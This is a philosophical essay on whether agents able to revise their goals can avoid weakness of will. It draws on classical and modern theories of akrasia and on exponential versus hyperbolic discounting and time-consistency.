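# Weakness of will in agents that reassess their goals, and whether it can be avoided

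## What the gap is and what calling it unavoidable would mean

A person shows weakness of will when she could do what she thinks best, or what she had firmly decided to do, but does something else. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether this really happens and, if it does, what has gone wrong in the person. An agent that can revise its goals faces a further difficulty, because it must be able to drop a plan when circumstances change, and that ability may also let it drop a plan for no good reason. The philosophy of action, decision theory and psychology all bear on whether such an agent could keep this ability and still avoid weakness of will.

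### The report case

Ruth has a report due tomorrow morning. This evening she weighs everything she thinks relevant: the deadline, her tiredness, and a film she has wanted to see for months. She concludes that it would be best to finish the report tonight. Her laptop works, she is well enough to write, and nobody is stopping her. She watches the whole film instead, thinking now and then that she ought to be writing.

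Ruth's conclusion at eight o'clock is her *best judgment*, meaning her verdict on which available action is best after weighing everything she considers relevant. A best judgment is *prudential* when it concerns the agent's own good over time, as hers mostly does. "Best" describes the action, not the judgment, which may be mistaken, as Stroud and Svirsky point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008). They also distinguish a best judgment from a judgment that an action is better in one respect. A man who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, has judged the mousse better overall. Similarly, if Ruth had thought the report better for her career but the film better overall, choosing the film would not have gone against her best judgment.

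As described, Ruth's case is one of *akrasia*, which means acting freely and intentionally against the best judgment one holds at that moment. This definition is slightly stricter than the one Donald Davidson gave in 1970. As Tappolet explains in *Weakness of Will*, philosophers require that the action be free, which rules out compulsion, and that the judgment be held at the time, which rules out a change of mind. If a few details were different, Ruth's evening would not be a case of akrasia, though an onlooker would still see her watching a film with her report unfinished.

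Suppose she had seen the danger on Monday. She knew that by Thursday evening she would want to watch something, and she resolved to write anyway. On Thursday she wants to watch a film, thinks the matter over again, persuades herself that an hour of writing before breakfast will do, and puts the film on. She is not akratic, because she now judges watching the film best. But she has broken a resolution, since she has given up, without good reason, an intention she formed in order to withstand this very wish. Richard Holton, who developed the theory of resolutions, once reserved the term "weakness of will" for such *broken resolutions*. He and Joshua May later studied how ordinary speakers use the term and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that the everyday notion is a loose cluster, which neither Holton's earlier definition nor Alfred Mele's rival view quite fits. That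 is a fair reason to let "weakness of will" cover both akrasia and broken resolutions.

An agent can show both failures and still do what she judged best. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, discuss Rosemary, who judges that she should not have an abortion, decides to have one anyway, and then leaves the clinic because she is afraid of the pain. They count her as weak twice, first for deciding against her judgment and then for failing to hold to her decision, since fear rather than her judgment moved her to leave. They infer that an agent needs a capacity for resolve in addition to the capacities for judging and for deciding as one judges. An observer who compared only Rosemary's final action with her judgment would miss both failures.

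Suppose instead that the client phones Ruth at half past eight and moves the deadline back a week, so she stops work and watches the film. This change of mind is reasonable and involves no failure. In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praises a similar change of mind by Neoptolemus, who in a play by Sophocles agrees to a plan of deceit, finds that lying pains him, and abandons the plan.

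Compulsion is harder to separate from akrasia. If Ruth cannot turn the film off, she is not free, and so not akratic. The philosopher Gary Watson, whose argument Tappolet sets out, thought that everyone we call weak is likewise unable to resist. If Ruth chose not to resist, she had changed her judgment. If she could have tried harder and did not, the reason cannot be that she thought the effort not worth making, since that would also be a change of mind, or that she misjudged how much effort it would take, which is a different fault. For Watson, the weak person differs from the compulsive only in that normal self-control, which she ought to have developed, would have been enough. Against this, Stroud and Svirsky cite J. L. Austin's example of a diner who calmly takes two portions of ice cream when one is his share. The example makes it hard to believe that an irresistible force lies behind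 every lapse, though acting calmly does not prove that a person could have done otherwise.

In the last variant, Ruth comes home, sits in her usual seat, and turns on the television as she does every night. She does not think of the report until midnight. Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, treats such slips as a separate category. Ruth failed to bring her judgment and intention to mind at the right time, though nothing was wrong with either and she never went back on them.

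A *judgment-action gap* occurs when an agent is able to do what it judges best, or what it had resolved to do, but does something else. Akrasia and broken resolutions are gaps, but reasonable changes of mind and compulsion are not. Whether slips count depends on whether Ruth was "able" to write a report she was not thinking of. They are better left out, because any agent with a limited memory will forget things, so counting forgetting as a gap would make it too easy to prove the gap unavoidable.

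### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates disputes the common opinion that many people know what is best and can do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He first gets his imagined opponents to grant that a pleasure is bad only because it brings greater pain later or prevents greater pleasures. "Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for one thing, so "the good" can replace "pleasure" in the common explanation. The explanation becomes that a man does evil, knowing it to be evil, because the good overcomes him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. He argues that being overcome can only mean taking a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and that this is a mistake in measurement. Pleasures close at hand look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and a person with a proper art of measurement would correct for the distance.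 He concludes that no one who knows or believes a better course is open to him, and is free to take it, will take the worse.

On this view, Ruth overestimated the pleasure of the film because it was so near. When she pressed play, she must have thought watching it was the better choice, whatever she told herself. But someone who denies that pleasure is the only good need not accept the substitution. Socrates also assumes that a person who has measured correctly will choose accordingly, which is the point in dispute.

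Aristotle objects that Socrates' theory conflicts with experience, because the incontinent man (his term for the akratic) does not think the act good until passion takes hold. Yet he concedes much to Socrates in his own explanation. A man may have knowledge without using it, as he does when asleep, mad or drunk, and when overcome by passion he may recite the right principle the way an actor speaks his lines. Aristotle therefore accepts the point Socrates cared about, that passion does not overpower knowledge in the strict sense. It overpowers only the perception of the particular case. Aristotle also distinguishes weak people, who deliberate but do not abide by the result, from hasty people, who act on passion before they deliberate. Only the weak are strictly akratic, because the hasty have reached no verdict to act against.

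### What an agent changes when it reassesses its goals

*Flexible goal assessment* is the ability to re-evaluate, adopt, rank and drop goals as circumstances and information change. An agent can use it at three levels.

Ruth may revise the means to her goal. Typing is slow, so she dictates the report instead, but she still aims to finish it. She may revise a subordinate goal, one she holds for the sake of another. She wanted to finish the report to keep the client, so when the client writes that a one-page summary would do as well, she drops the report and writes the summary. Or she may revise the standard by which she ranks her goals. She comes to think that she has given work too much weight for years, and that a free evening matters more than a satisfied client. She now ranks the film above the report, though she has learned nothing new about either.

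If Ruth changes only her means or her subordinate goals, the change can be checked against what she ultimately cares about. Anyone who knew that could tell whether she had revised sensibly, by asking whether dictating is faster, for example, or whether the client would be content with a page. But if what she ultimately cares about changes, choosing the film is wrong by her old standard and right by her new one, and using either standard to settle the matter assumes that it is the correct one. At eight in the evening, even Ruth might find it hard to tell a real insight about her life from a convenient excuse.

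A change of standard can also make a gap disappear. Aristotle compares the incontinent man with the profligate, who holds on principle that one should always pursue the pleasure of the moment. The profligate has no gap because he acts as he judges, but Aristotle thinks him the worse of the two, because the incontinent man keeps the right principle and can still recover. Alison McIntyre similarly argues, as Stroud and Svirsky report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person who gives in and stays clear-headed about it has typically done better than one who gives in and decides that it was for the best. An agent that adjusted its standard to fit whatever it was about to do would never show a gap, but that would not be evidence that it acted well. Any proposal to remove the gap therefore has to be judged by its effect on the standard as well as by how many gaps remain.

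### Three claims about unavoidability

People who call the gap unavoidable may mean any of the following.

- The *possibility claim*: any agent able to reassess its goals is able to act against its best judgment.
- The *inevitability claim*: any bounded agent that reassesses its goals will sometimes show a judgment-action gap.
- The *optimality claim*: the best design for such a bounded agent has a rate of judgment-action gaps above zero.

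Every person is a *bounded agent*, one with limited information, time, memory or computing power. An agent without limits could work out beforehand what to do in every situation that might arise, so new facts would never give it reason to reconsider. Ruth could not foresee the client's call, so she has to leave herself room to respond to it. Limits also affect an agent's judgment about what is best. A review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his view that people often choose without judging any option best, usually because they lack the time or resources to find out which is. Someone who chooses this way cannot be akratic, because she has no best judgment to act against, but she can still break a resolution.

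Most philosophers now accept that akrasia occurs. In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum asks what justifies this belief, since an apparently akratic person might have briefly changed her mind and then regretted it. He answers with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows she must not gossip about a famous client and has often resisted doing so, but tells a salacious story at a party and at once thinks she has been very stupid. Anyone who denies that she was akratic has to suppose that she gave up a stable and well-founded judgment for reasons she could see were bad, with no new information, and took it up again a minute later. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a more complicated explanation. The argument is good for cases like hers, but weaker for Ruth on an evening when the reasons are nearly balanced and her judgment wavers.

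Even if we grant that such cases occur, they show only that some agents can act against their best judgment. The possibility claim is about all agents that reassess their goals, so it needs an argument from the ability itself. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) contains a suggestion from R. Jay Wallace that the capacity that lets an agent act rationally at all also brings the risk of incontinence. Amaya similarly concludes that the possibility of mistakes is built into whatever powers make us agents, though he mainly has slips in mind. A single agent that reassessed its goals, formed best judgments, and could not help acting on them would refute the possibility claim. R. M. Hare thought that all of us are like this, since on his account anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something now, and is able to do it, does it. The claim also has to assume that reassessing goals includes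 reaching an overall verdict. Aristotle denied that animals can be incontinent because they have no universal judgments, and a creature that merely switched from goal to goal would have no overall verdict to act against.

Showing that a bounded agent must sometimes fail, and not only that it can, takes a further premise. Suppose that an agent has at least some fixed chance *p* of failing at every temptation, whatever has happened before. Its chance of getting through *n* temptations without failing is then at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is 1% and the agent faces one temptation a day, its chance of a year without failure is below 3%. But suppose instead that the agent learns, so that its chance of failing is 1/4 at the first temptation, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. It can fail every time, yet its chance of never failing, even over an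 unlimited number of temptations, is one half. The inevitability claim therefore requires a reason why limits on information, time or memory should keep the chance of failure from falling in this way. Neither Wallace's remark nor Amaya's argument provides one. Human lapses, however many, would not provide one either, because they might come from peculiarities of human psychology that another bounded agent could lack. A single bounded agent that went on reassessing its goals and never showed a gap would refute the inevitability claim.

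The inevitability claim does not depend on the possibility claim either. If Socrates was right that nobody acts against a judgment they hold at the time, the possibility claim is false. But people would still abandon resolutions they ought to have kept (as Tappolet notes, nobody doubts that this happens), and each such case is a gap.

The optimality claim concerns a *trade-off*, in which getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth resolves to work on each of a hundred evenings. On ten of them something happens that makes it right to stop, and on the other ninety the only distraction is a film. If she never reconsiders, she breaks no resolutions but works through the ten evenings when she should have stopped, losing 6 units of value each time, or 60 in all. If she reconsiders whenever something seems important, she stops on those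 ten evenings but also gives in to the film on fifteen others, losing 2 units each time, or 30 in all. She therefore does better with fifteen broken resolutions than with none. If each lapse lost her 5 units instead, she would lose 75 in all and do better by never reconsidering.

None of this makes a lapse good in itself. The fifteen wasted evenings are still a loss, and Ruth would be better off with a third policy that stopped her only on the right evenings and took less than 30 units to run. If the inevitability claim were true, no such policy could exist, and the optimality claim would follow because every design, including the best one, would have gaps. The gap would then be a misfortune common to all designs, and nobody would have shown that it was worth having. Showing that it is worth having requires that gap-free designs be available and do worse. The evidence would have to come from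 comparing designs that work under the same limits and face the same run of temptations and real news, counting the harm done by rigidity as well as by lapses. A gap-free design that did at least as well as all the others would refute the optimality claim.

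## How a judgment about what is best leads to action, and where the link can break

At eight o'clock Ruth judges that it would be best to finish the report, but ten minutes later she is watching the film. To act on her judgment, she would have had to choose or intend to write, and then do it. Philosophers disagree about which step she failed at, and some deny that anyone can fail in this way.

### Judging as commanding oneself

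According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare's denial of weakness of will starts from the idea that value judgments exist to guide conduct. For Hare, a judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" No description can answer that question. If Ruth learns that the report still needs four pages, she still has to decide whether to write them. A command to herself, "Let me write the report", does answer it. So "I ought to write the report" entails "Let me write the report", and Ruth cannot sincerely accept the judgment while refusing the command. Hare thought that sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, provided that the moment has come and one is physically and psychologically able. It follows that if Ruth is able to write now and does not, she does not judge that she ought to.

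Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people cannot do what they judge best. He thought Medea, for example, was helpless against her emotions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. When Ruth tells herself that she really ought to be writing, she may mean only that most people would say she should.

Both things surely happen. But Hare's argument that nothing else ever happens depends on his claim about commands, which he called a tautology. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* describes someone who intends to get up but stays in bed. She would like to stay there, but she doesn't intend to. She has overlooked no means, since she can simply get up. She appears to fail at carrying out her intention, and if such a case is possible, a person can accept a command to herself and still not obey it. Hare could reply that she never fully accepted it. He would then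 need some sign of acceptance other than obedience, or he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

Hare also thought it would be worse to deny any special tie between judging an action best and doing it, because leaving the best action undone would then be no odder than judging one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. Michael Bratman adds that thinking about what is best would then matter to a decision only as thinking about what is chic does, for people who happen to care. Neither consequence is believable. But a judgment might guide action without determining it every time. Edward Hinchman, in *Receptivity and the Will*, describes a common version of this position, on which an agent can sometimes, but not always, act against her judgment. That would rule out an agent that never did what it judged best, but leave open whether an agent could always do so.

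### A conclusion the agent never draws

Donald Davidson looked for a middle position of this kind. He accepted three claims:

- If an agent wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
- An agent who judges *a* to be the better action has a stronger desire to do *a* than to do *b*.
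- Some actions are incontinent, which is Davidson's word for akratic.

He admitted that he could not prove the claim about incontinent actions, but he was certain of it. The three claims look inconsistent. Ruth judges that it would be better to write than to watch the film, so she wants to write more than she wants to watch. She believes she is free to do either, so if she intentionally does one of them, she writes. Yet she intentionally watches the film.

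Davidson's solution depends on his definition of an incontinent action, in which the agent judges the alternative better *all things considered*. He took these words to mark a difference in logical form. Early in her deliberation, Ruth makes conditional judgments such as "In light of the deadline, writing is better than watching" and "In light of my tiredness, watching is better than writing." She cannot drop the conditions, because she would then believe both that writing is better and that watching is better. Next she judges that, in light of everything she thinks relevant, writing is better. This judgment takes in far more considerations, but it is still conditional. Its form is "In light of *e*, *a* is better than *b*", where *e* stands for all those considerations, and not yet the unconditional "*a* is better than *b*."

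The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Davidson's akratic agent to Hercule Poirot, who may notice that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Davidson's claim that people want more what they judge better applies only to unconditional judgments. Ruth can therefore judge writing better in light of everything, fail to conclude unconditionally that it is better, and watch the film without contradicting any of Davidson's three claims. She is still irrational, because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires an agent to do what she judges best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to her. She has a reason for watching the film, but by her own judgment it is not sufficient, so she cannot make full sense of what she is doing.

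The main objection to this solution is that some people seem to get past Poirot's stage and still act against their judgment. In Bratman's example, Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, though he needs to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that he is still undecided, yet on Davidson's principles he cannot have reached a conclusion.

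Davidson takes an intention to be an unconditional judgment, so on his view the akratic agent also reasons strangely. Ruth must have gone from "In light of everything, writing is better" to "Watching is better." *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will* (Henden 2004) compares such an agent to someone who thinks that all the available evidence makes it more probable than not that smoking causes cancer, but who concludes that it probably does not. We would be more inclined to call this person mad than weak. If a best judgment is a verdict, as Ruth's was, then Davidson agrees with Hare that nobody acts intentionally against one while believing herself free to follow it, and the failure he describes comes before the verdict.

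### Whether the fault lies in the agent's beliefs

Some philosophers keep the idea that to intend something is to judge it best, and look for a better account of how such judgments go wrong. Lumer (2005), in *Intentions Are Optimality Beliefs*, defines an intention as the kind of mental state that fairly reliably causes a system's behaviour and sets the target for it, where the system can both have attitudes towards its own behaviour and produce that behaviour. He argues that in humans this state is the belief that an action is the best one available, because that belief fits how people decide and act. People usually deliberate by weighing advantages and disadvantages, which is a way of finding out which action is best. Once they have found out, they intend that action without any noticeable further step, and when they get down to acting they try to single out exactly one action. Lumer objects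 to Bratman's rival view that intentions are a separate kind of attitude, because it doesn't explain why people pass so smoothly from deliberation to intention.

Ties are a problem for this theory. In another of Bratman's examples, which Henden discusses, a man can stop at one of two bookshops after work but not both, and he thinks they are equally good. He decides on one and so intends to go there, though he does not believe that going there is better. Henden suggests that an intention may instead be a judgment that an action is worth doing, or good enough to do. People can make that judgment about one option without comparing it with any other. Ruth could then think, without contradiction, that the film is worth watching and that the report is better. Her weakness would be settling for something good enough when she knew of something better.

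On Lumer's theory, by contrast, Ruth's intention to watch the film is a belief that watching it is best. If she also believes that writing is best, she has two incompatible beliefs and is acting on the one with weaker grounds. Lumer gives two explanations of how temptation causes this. One is temporal myopia. Long-term consequences are more complex than short-term ones, so a person with little time to think will mainly consider the short-term ones. Ruth can immediately see that the film will be enjoyable, but she would need time to work out how a late report might affect her standing with the client. The other is that emotions change what people value for its own sake. At the end of a frustrating day, Ruth may care more about comfort than she did at noon.

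The myopia is close to Socrates' error of measurement, but Lumer gives a reason for it. Both explanations show why Ruth might come to think the film best, but they explain less well how she could think so while still believing that the report is better. If the new belief replaces the old one, she has changed her mind and is not akratic. If she keeps both, something must prevent her from comparing them. Yet Sam seems to have compared his own conflicting beliefs when faced with his friend's question, and gone on drinking.

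Philip Pettit and Michael Smith classify theories of weakness of will, compulsion and similar failures by whether they treat them as practical failures, failures of reason, or both. Some theories treat them as practical failures but not as failures of reason. The agent has lost her autonomy, for example, though her reasoning is sound. Most theories treat them as failures of reason but trace them to a shortcoming in the agent's thinking, such as ignorance, error, inattention or bad logic. Davidson's undrawn conclusion and Lumer's myopia are examples. Pettit and Smith think that the failures can be both failures of reason and distinctively practical, so that a person's practical reason may break down even though her beliefs and inferences are in order.

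If every lapse comes from ignorance or haste, a bounded agent should lapse less often when it has better information and more time to think, and an agent without limits would never lapse. If the failure instead lies in moving from judgment to action, an agent could know everything relevant, reason perfectly about it, and still not do what it judged best.

### A power to choose against the verdict

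R. Jay Wallace thinks the link can break when an agent chooses what to do. He holds that rational agents have a capacity to choose that is distinct from their beliefs and desires, and that a choice need not express any view about what is good. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (Wallace 2001) defends this view against Christine Korsgaard, who holds that to choose an action is to accept a principle that gives one a reason to do it. Wallace imagines himself spitefully resolving to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is good in any way. Korsgaard argues that a choice belongs to an agent only if the agent can fail to follow through on it. Wallace agrees, but says his resolution meets this condition because he might forget the cookbooks in the kitchen. He needs a plan that he can fail to carry out, and he can have one without thinking it justified.

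In a more familiar case, someone turns on the television although she knows that no programme is worth watching and that working would be better. She may then keep flipping through the channels out of what Wallace calls volitional inertia. He thinks people choose in this way only when a desire or emotion presents the action as attractive. If the book-burner gets interested in a football match, his anger will already have faded, and he will almost certainly stop.

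Wallace explains akrasia as "a hazardous by-product" of the capacity that makes rational agency possible. On this account, rational agents can reach conclusions about what they have reason to do and choose accordingly, which requires the power to choose independently of the desires they happen to have. But that power also lets them treat their disposition to do what they ought as one more desire, step back from it, and choose something else.

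The doubtful step is treating the disposition to do what one ought as a further desire. An agent might be able to set aside hunger, anger and the wish to see a film, yet be unable to set aside her own verdict. Her choices would then be independent of her desires but not of her judgment. Wallace's own comparison with belief suggests that such an agent is at least conceivable. It is paradoxical to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", because believing something commits a person to its truth. Wallace points out that it is not paradoxical to say "It would be best to write, but I intend to watch the film", and concludes that choice is freer than belief. But no one thinks less of a person's reason because she cannot believe what she takes to be false. Wallace therefore needs an argument that a similar inability to choose against one's judgment would make rational agency impossible.

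He does not try to provide one. He says he will not argue directly for the separate capacity to choose, and one of his main reasons for distinguishing choice from judgment is that akrasia would otherwise be impossible. This is a good reason if we want to understand people, who do seem to be akratic, but it would be circular as a proof that every agent able to reassess its goals can be akratic.

### Trusting one's own judgment

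Gary Watson worries, in a passage that Hinchman quotes, that if the will is this independent, going against reason amounts to a choice among possible commitments. Ruth would have committed herself to the film as another person might commit herself to the report, and it would be hard to say how she had failed by her own standards. Hinchman agrees with Wallace that akrasia is a by-product of what makes rational agency possible, but thinks he can explain it without a separate faculty of the will.

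*Receptivity and the Will* begins with the point that nobody can act on a judgment while still deliberating about it. As long as Ruth is seriously wondering whether to rely on her conclusion that she should write, she is still deliberating and cannot yet act on it. At some point she has to close the question. After that, further deliberation cannot guide her, but she should not follow her conclusion blindly, because it may have been a poor one or something may have changed.

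Hinchman answers that Ruth must trust her judgment. By this he means that she must follow it without weighing it up again, while remaining disposed to stop if there are signs that she formed it badly. She does not look for such signs, but if the client phoned about the deadline, or she noticed that she had misread the date, she would not simply carry on. Hinchman thinks that an agent without this sensitivity would either deliberate repeatedly or be unable to change its mind.

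When the sensitivity is triggered, Ruth stops trusting her judgment that she should write. She may then reopen the question, and either decide that the film is best after all or confirm that she should write. In neither case has she been akratic so far. But she may instead leave the question closed, so that she still judges that she should write but does not let that judgment guide her, and puts on the film. This is akrasia as Hinchman understands it, and he describes it as going halfway towards a change of mind.

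He sees the same pattern in a dieter whose mother-in-law serves cherry pie. If the dieter notices that sugar cravings are ruining her concentration, and so wonders whether this is the right week to start, she is deliberating again, as she should. If it merely feels wrong to start tonight, and she eats the pie while still judging that she should not, she is akratic. She is treating her own judgment as though it were someone else's. A person can reject someone else's advice without working out what to do instead, but she can rationally reject her own judgment only by replacing it with another.

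In Hinchman's theory, a judgment can fail to produce a choice because judging and choosing involve accepting different things. A person *accepts* something when she is disposed to act as if it were true, whether or not she believes it. To judge that she ought to write is to accept that she has a reason to write without deliberating further, and that she has this reason on her own authority. To choose to write is to accept that she has judged in favour of writing and was wise to do so. Ruth can therefore treat the question as settled without treating herself as having settled it wisely. When she chooses the film, she acts as if she had judged in its favour, though she has not.

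Hinchman explains failures to carry out an intention in the same way, as mistrust of the intention. A tennis player returning a fast serve may judge, choose and act all at once, but we can still tell her failures apart by what she says afterwards. "But I knew I needed to pass him!" suggests that she did not choose what she judged best, whereas "But I meant to pass!" suggests that she did not do what she chose.

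A natural objection is that Ruth does not mistrust her judgment, since she thinks it perfectly sound. Hinchman replies that trusting someone is different from believing that person trustworthy. A climber may consider his instructor the most competent partner he could have and still stop five feet up, unable to rely on him. This example shows that mistrust can occur without a belief that would justify it, but not that mistrust occurs in every case of akrasia. If the only sign that Ruth mistrusts her judgment is that she does not follow it, then calling this mistrust only redescribes her failure. Hinchman does make one suggestion that psychologists could test. He proposes that people who suspect that depression has got the better of them will tend not to trust their conclusions, and so will tend to be akratic. Confirming this would support his account for people in this condition, but would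 not tell us much about someone who cheerfully watches a film.

### An agent that never misuses the power

Suppose that Nora has the power Wallace describes. Whenever she judges an action best, she could step back from that judgment and choose something else, but she never does. This is no more contradictory than a driver being able to run red lights but never running one. Wallace says that the power "can be put to use" against the agent's judgment, but it does not follow that Nora will ever use hers that way. Strabbing, in *Attributability, Weakness of Will, and the Importance of Just Having the Capacity*, uses the difference between having a capacity and exercising it to explain how weak-willed people can be responsible for what they do. Because Nora has the capacity, the possibility claim is true of her. Because she never exercises it, she is a counterexample to the inevitability claim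 if she is also a bounded agent that goes on reassessing its goals.

The sensitivity Hinchman describes is bound to be imperfect in a bounded agent, but its mistakes do not by themselves produce akrasia. He says himself that people often trust themselves when they should not, and fail to trust themselves when they should. Suppose that Nora makes both mistakes. When she overlooks a sign that her judgment was bad, she carries out a foolish decision, but she does what she judges best. When something makes her mistrust a good judgment, she reopens the question and wastes some time. Neither mistake is akrasia, because to be akratic she would have to withdraw her trust and then also fail to deliberate again.

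One might even design an agent that could not mistrust a judgment and leave it standing. Hinchman says that mistrusting a judgment and starting to deliberate again are distinct steps, though they often happen together. In this agent they would be a single step, so losing trust in a judgment would also reopen the question. The agent could still respond to evidence and change its mind. If Hinchman is right about what akrasia is, the agent would be incapable of it, and the possibility claim would be false.

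A defender of the possibility claim might answer that this agent does not really choose, since a choice must be something one can fail to follow through on. Wallace and Korsgaard both accept that condition, but an agent can meet it without being able to go wrong knowingly and freely. The agent might forget the cookbooks, lose its grip, or run out of time, and each of these would be a failure to follow through. So Wallace and Hinchman explain well how akrasia can happen in agents like us, but they do not show that every agent able to reassess its goals is susceptible to it.

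An agent built in this way would be immune to akrasia, but it would have to reconsider at every false alarm, even in the middle of something urgent. It would also deliberate again just when a temptation had unsettled it, with the film about to start. If it then talked itself into a new verdict and gave up a resolution for no good reason, it would do exactly what it judged best but still show a judgment-action gap.

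## How reassessing goals over time reverses an earlier decision

An agent that always acts on its current verdict carries out an earlier decision only if its verdict has not changed since. New facts can change a verdict, as the client's phone call did for Ruth, and an agent should respond to them. But people also seem to change their verdicts merely because a tempting option has come closer.

### An agent with a plan for everything

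Suppose that on Monday Ruth could list everything that might happen before Thursday night and decide what to do in each case. She would write the report if nothing unusual happens, watch the film if the client moves the deadline, and write a single page if the client asks for one. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that plans its whole life this way. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good the step was. Its *policy* assigns an action to every possible history of actions, observations and rewards, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value.

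This agent can be flexible. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, a diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. The diner's goal for dinner may change every evening, although the standard for choosing it stays the same.

Yet Ruth would never have reason to abandon a plan of this kind. Suppose that on Thursday, judging by the same standard, she found a better way to continue than the one she had planned. She could have included it in her plan on Monday, and the plan would have been better for it, as long as she gave Thursday's events some chance of happening. But she had already chosen the best plan, so there can be no better continuation. If she also does whatever her policy prescribes, she can change her subordinate goals freely and never show a judgment-action gap.

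This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that flexibility by itself makes weakness of will unavoidable, but it depends on several assumptions. The agent must foresee every observation it could make and know how likely each one is, given what it does. It must also be able to find the best of all its policies, which is hard because even with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion possible histories after twenty steps. Rewards in the distant future must count for little enough that a best policy exists. Finally, the mathematics assumes that the agent does what its policy prescribes, so the example cannot settle whether an agent can act against its own judgment.

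Above all, the standard must stay fixed. The example therefore counts against the possibility claim only if revising means and subordinate goals qualifies as reassessing goals. It does not affect the inevitability claim, because the agent is not bounded.

### How nearness changes the ranking

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call *discounting*. In exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. Its present value is *V* = *Aγ*ᴰ, where *A* is its undiscounted value, *D* is the delay in days, and *γ* is the fraction of its value it keeps per day. In hyperbolic discounting, *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means a steeper fall.

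Suppose Ruth discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1 per day. She can have a reward of 60 units, or wait one day longer for 100.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 60 units | Value of the 100 units | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 | the larger |
| 1 | 30 | 33.33 | the larger |
| ½ | 40 | 40 | neither |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | the smaller |

Her preference switches half a day before the smaller reward is due, because the extra day matters much more when it is close. Adding one day to a ten-day wait reduces a reward's value by only a twelfth, but waiting one day for something she could have now halves its value.

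The 60 units could represent a film at eight on Thursday evening, and the 100 units her satisfaction on Friday evening if she has finished the report. On Monday evening she values the film at 15 and the finished report at 20, so she resolves to write the report. From eight o'clock on Thursday morning she prefers the film, a *preference reversal* that happens even though she has learned nothing new about either.

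Exponential discounting produces no such switch. The values of the larger and smaller rewards are always in the ratio 100*γ* to 60, because the rest of the delay reduces both by the same factor. Ruth therefore always prefers the larger reward if *γ* is above 0.6 and the smaller if it is below 0.6, so even extreme impatience would not make her reverse her decision.

This holds only if she discounts both rewards at the same rate. If the smaller reward kept 50% of its value per day and the larger kept 55%, she would prefer the larger two days ahead (16.6 to 15) and the smaller at the moment of choice (60 to 55). A reversal also doesn't require the hyperbolic formula. *It will be worth it, in the end* compares hyperbolic discounting with *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which predicts the same behaviour. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a number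 *β*. If *β* is one half, Ruth prefers the larger reward in advance (50 to 30) and the smaller when she can have it immediately (60 to 50).

The evidence that people switch when these formulas predict is weak. In the preregistered study *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, researchers estimated how steeply each of 107 participants discounted £820 and £1,000, calculated the delays at which that person should switch, and asked about those delays. They found little evidence that either the hyperbolic or the exponential model could predict where reversals occur. The hyperbolic model predicted reversals somewhat better, but the exponential model generally fitted the answers better. The money was hypothetical. Each person also answered everything in about fifteen minutes, so the study compared near and distant choices but did not follow any decision over time.

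### Which ways of weighing the future are stable

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who chooses the best plan for the future, and is free to reconsider it, will generally not keep to it, even if everything turns out as expected. Whether he keeps to it depends on whether he weights a future pleasure by its calendar date or by its distance from the present. He may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this reason does not change as the day approaches. But if he also discounts the champagne because it is far away, he will give it more weight as it comes nearer. Strotz proved that when a discount depends only on distance, people will keep to their plans only if they discount exponentially. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

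Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents that change how they discount as they age. Let *d*ₜᵏ be the weight that the agent at time *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. They prove that the agent is *time-consistent*, so that its later selves still want to carry out its plan in every environment, if and only if for each *k* there is a number *α*ₖ such that

*d*ₜᵏ = *α*ₖ*d*ₜ¹ for all *t* ≥ *k*.

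A later self may therefore care more or less about everything that remains, but it must weigh the remaining dates in the same proportions as the first self did. Keeping the same proportions is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It is also necessary because if two selves weigh a pair of dates in different proportions, there are two rewards, one for each date, that they rank differently.

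An agent can satisfy this condition and still grow more patient. Suppose it always gives day *t* the weight 1/*t*². On day 1, it values a reward tomorrow at 25% of the same reward today. On day 10, it values a reward tomorrow at about 83%. It never reverses a plan, because it weighs days 10 and 11 in the same proportion on day 1 as on day 10. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) includes a time-consistent scheme under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

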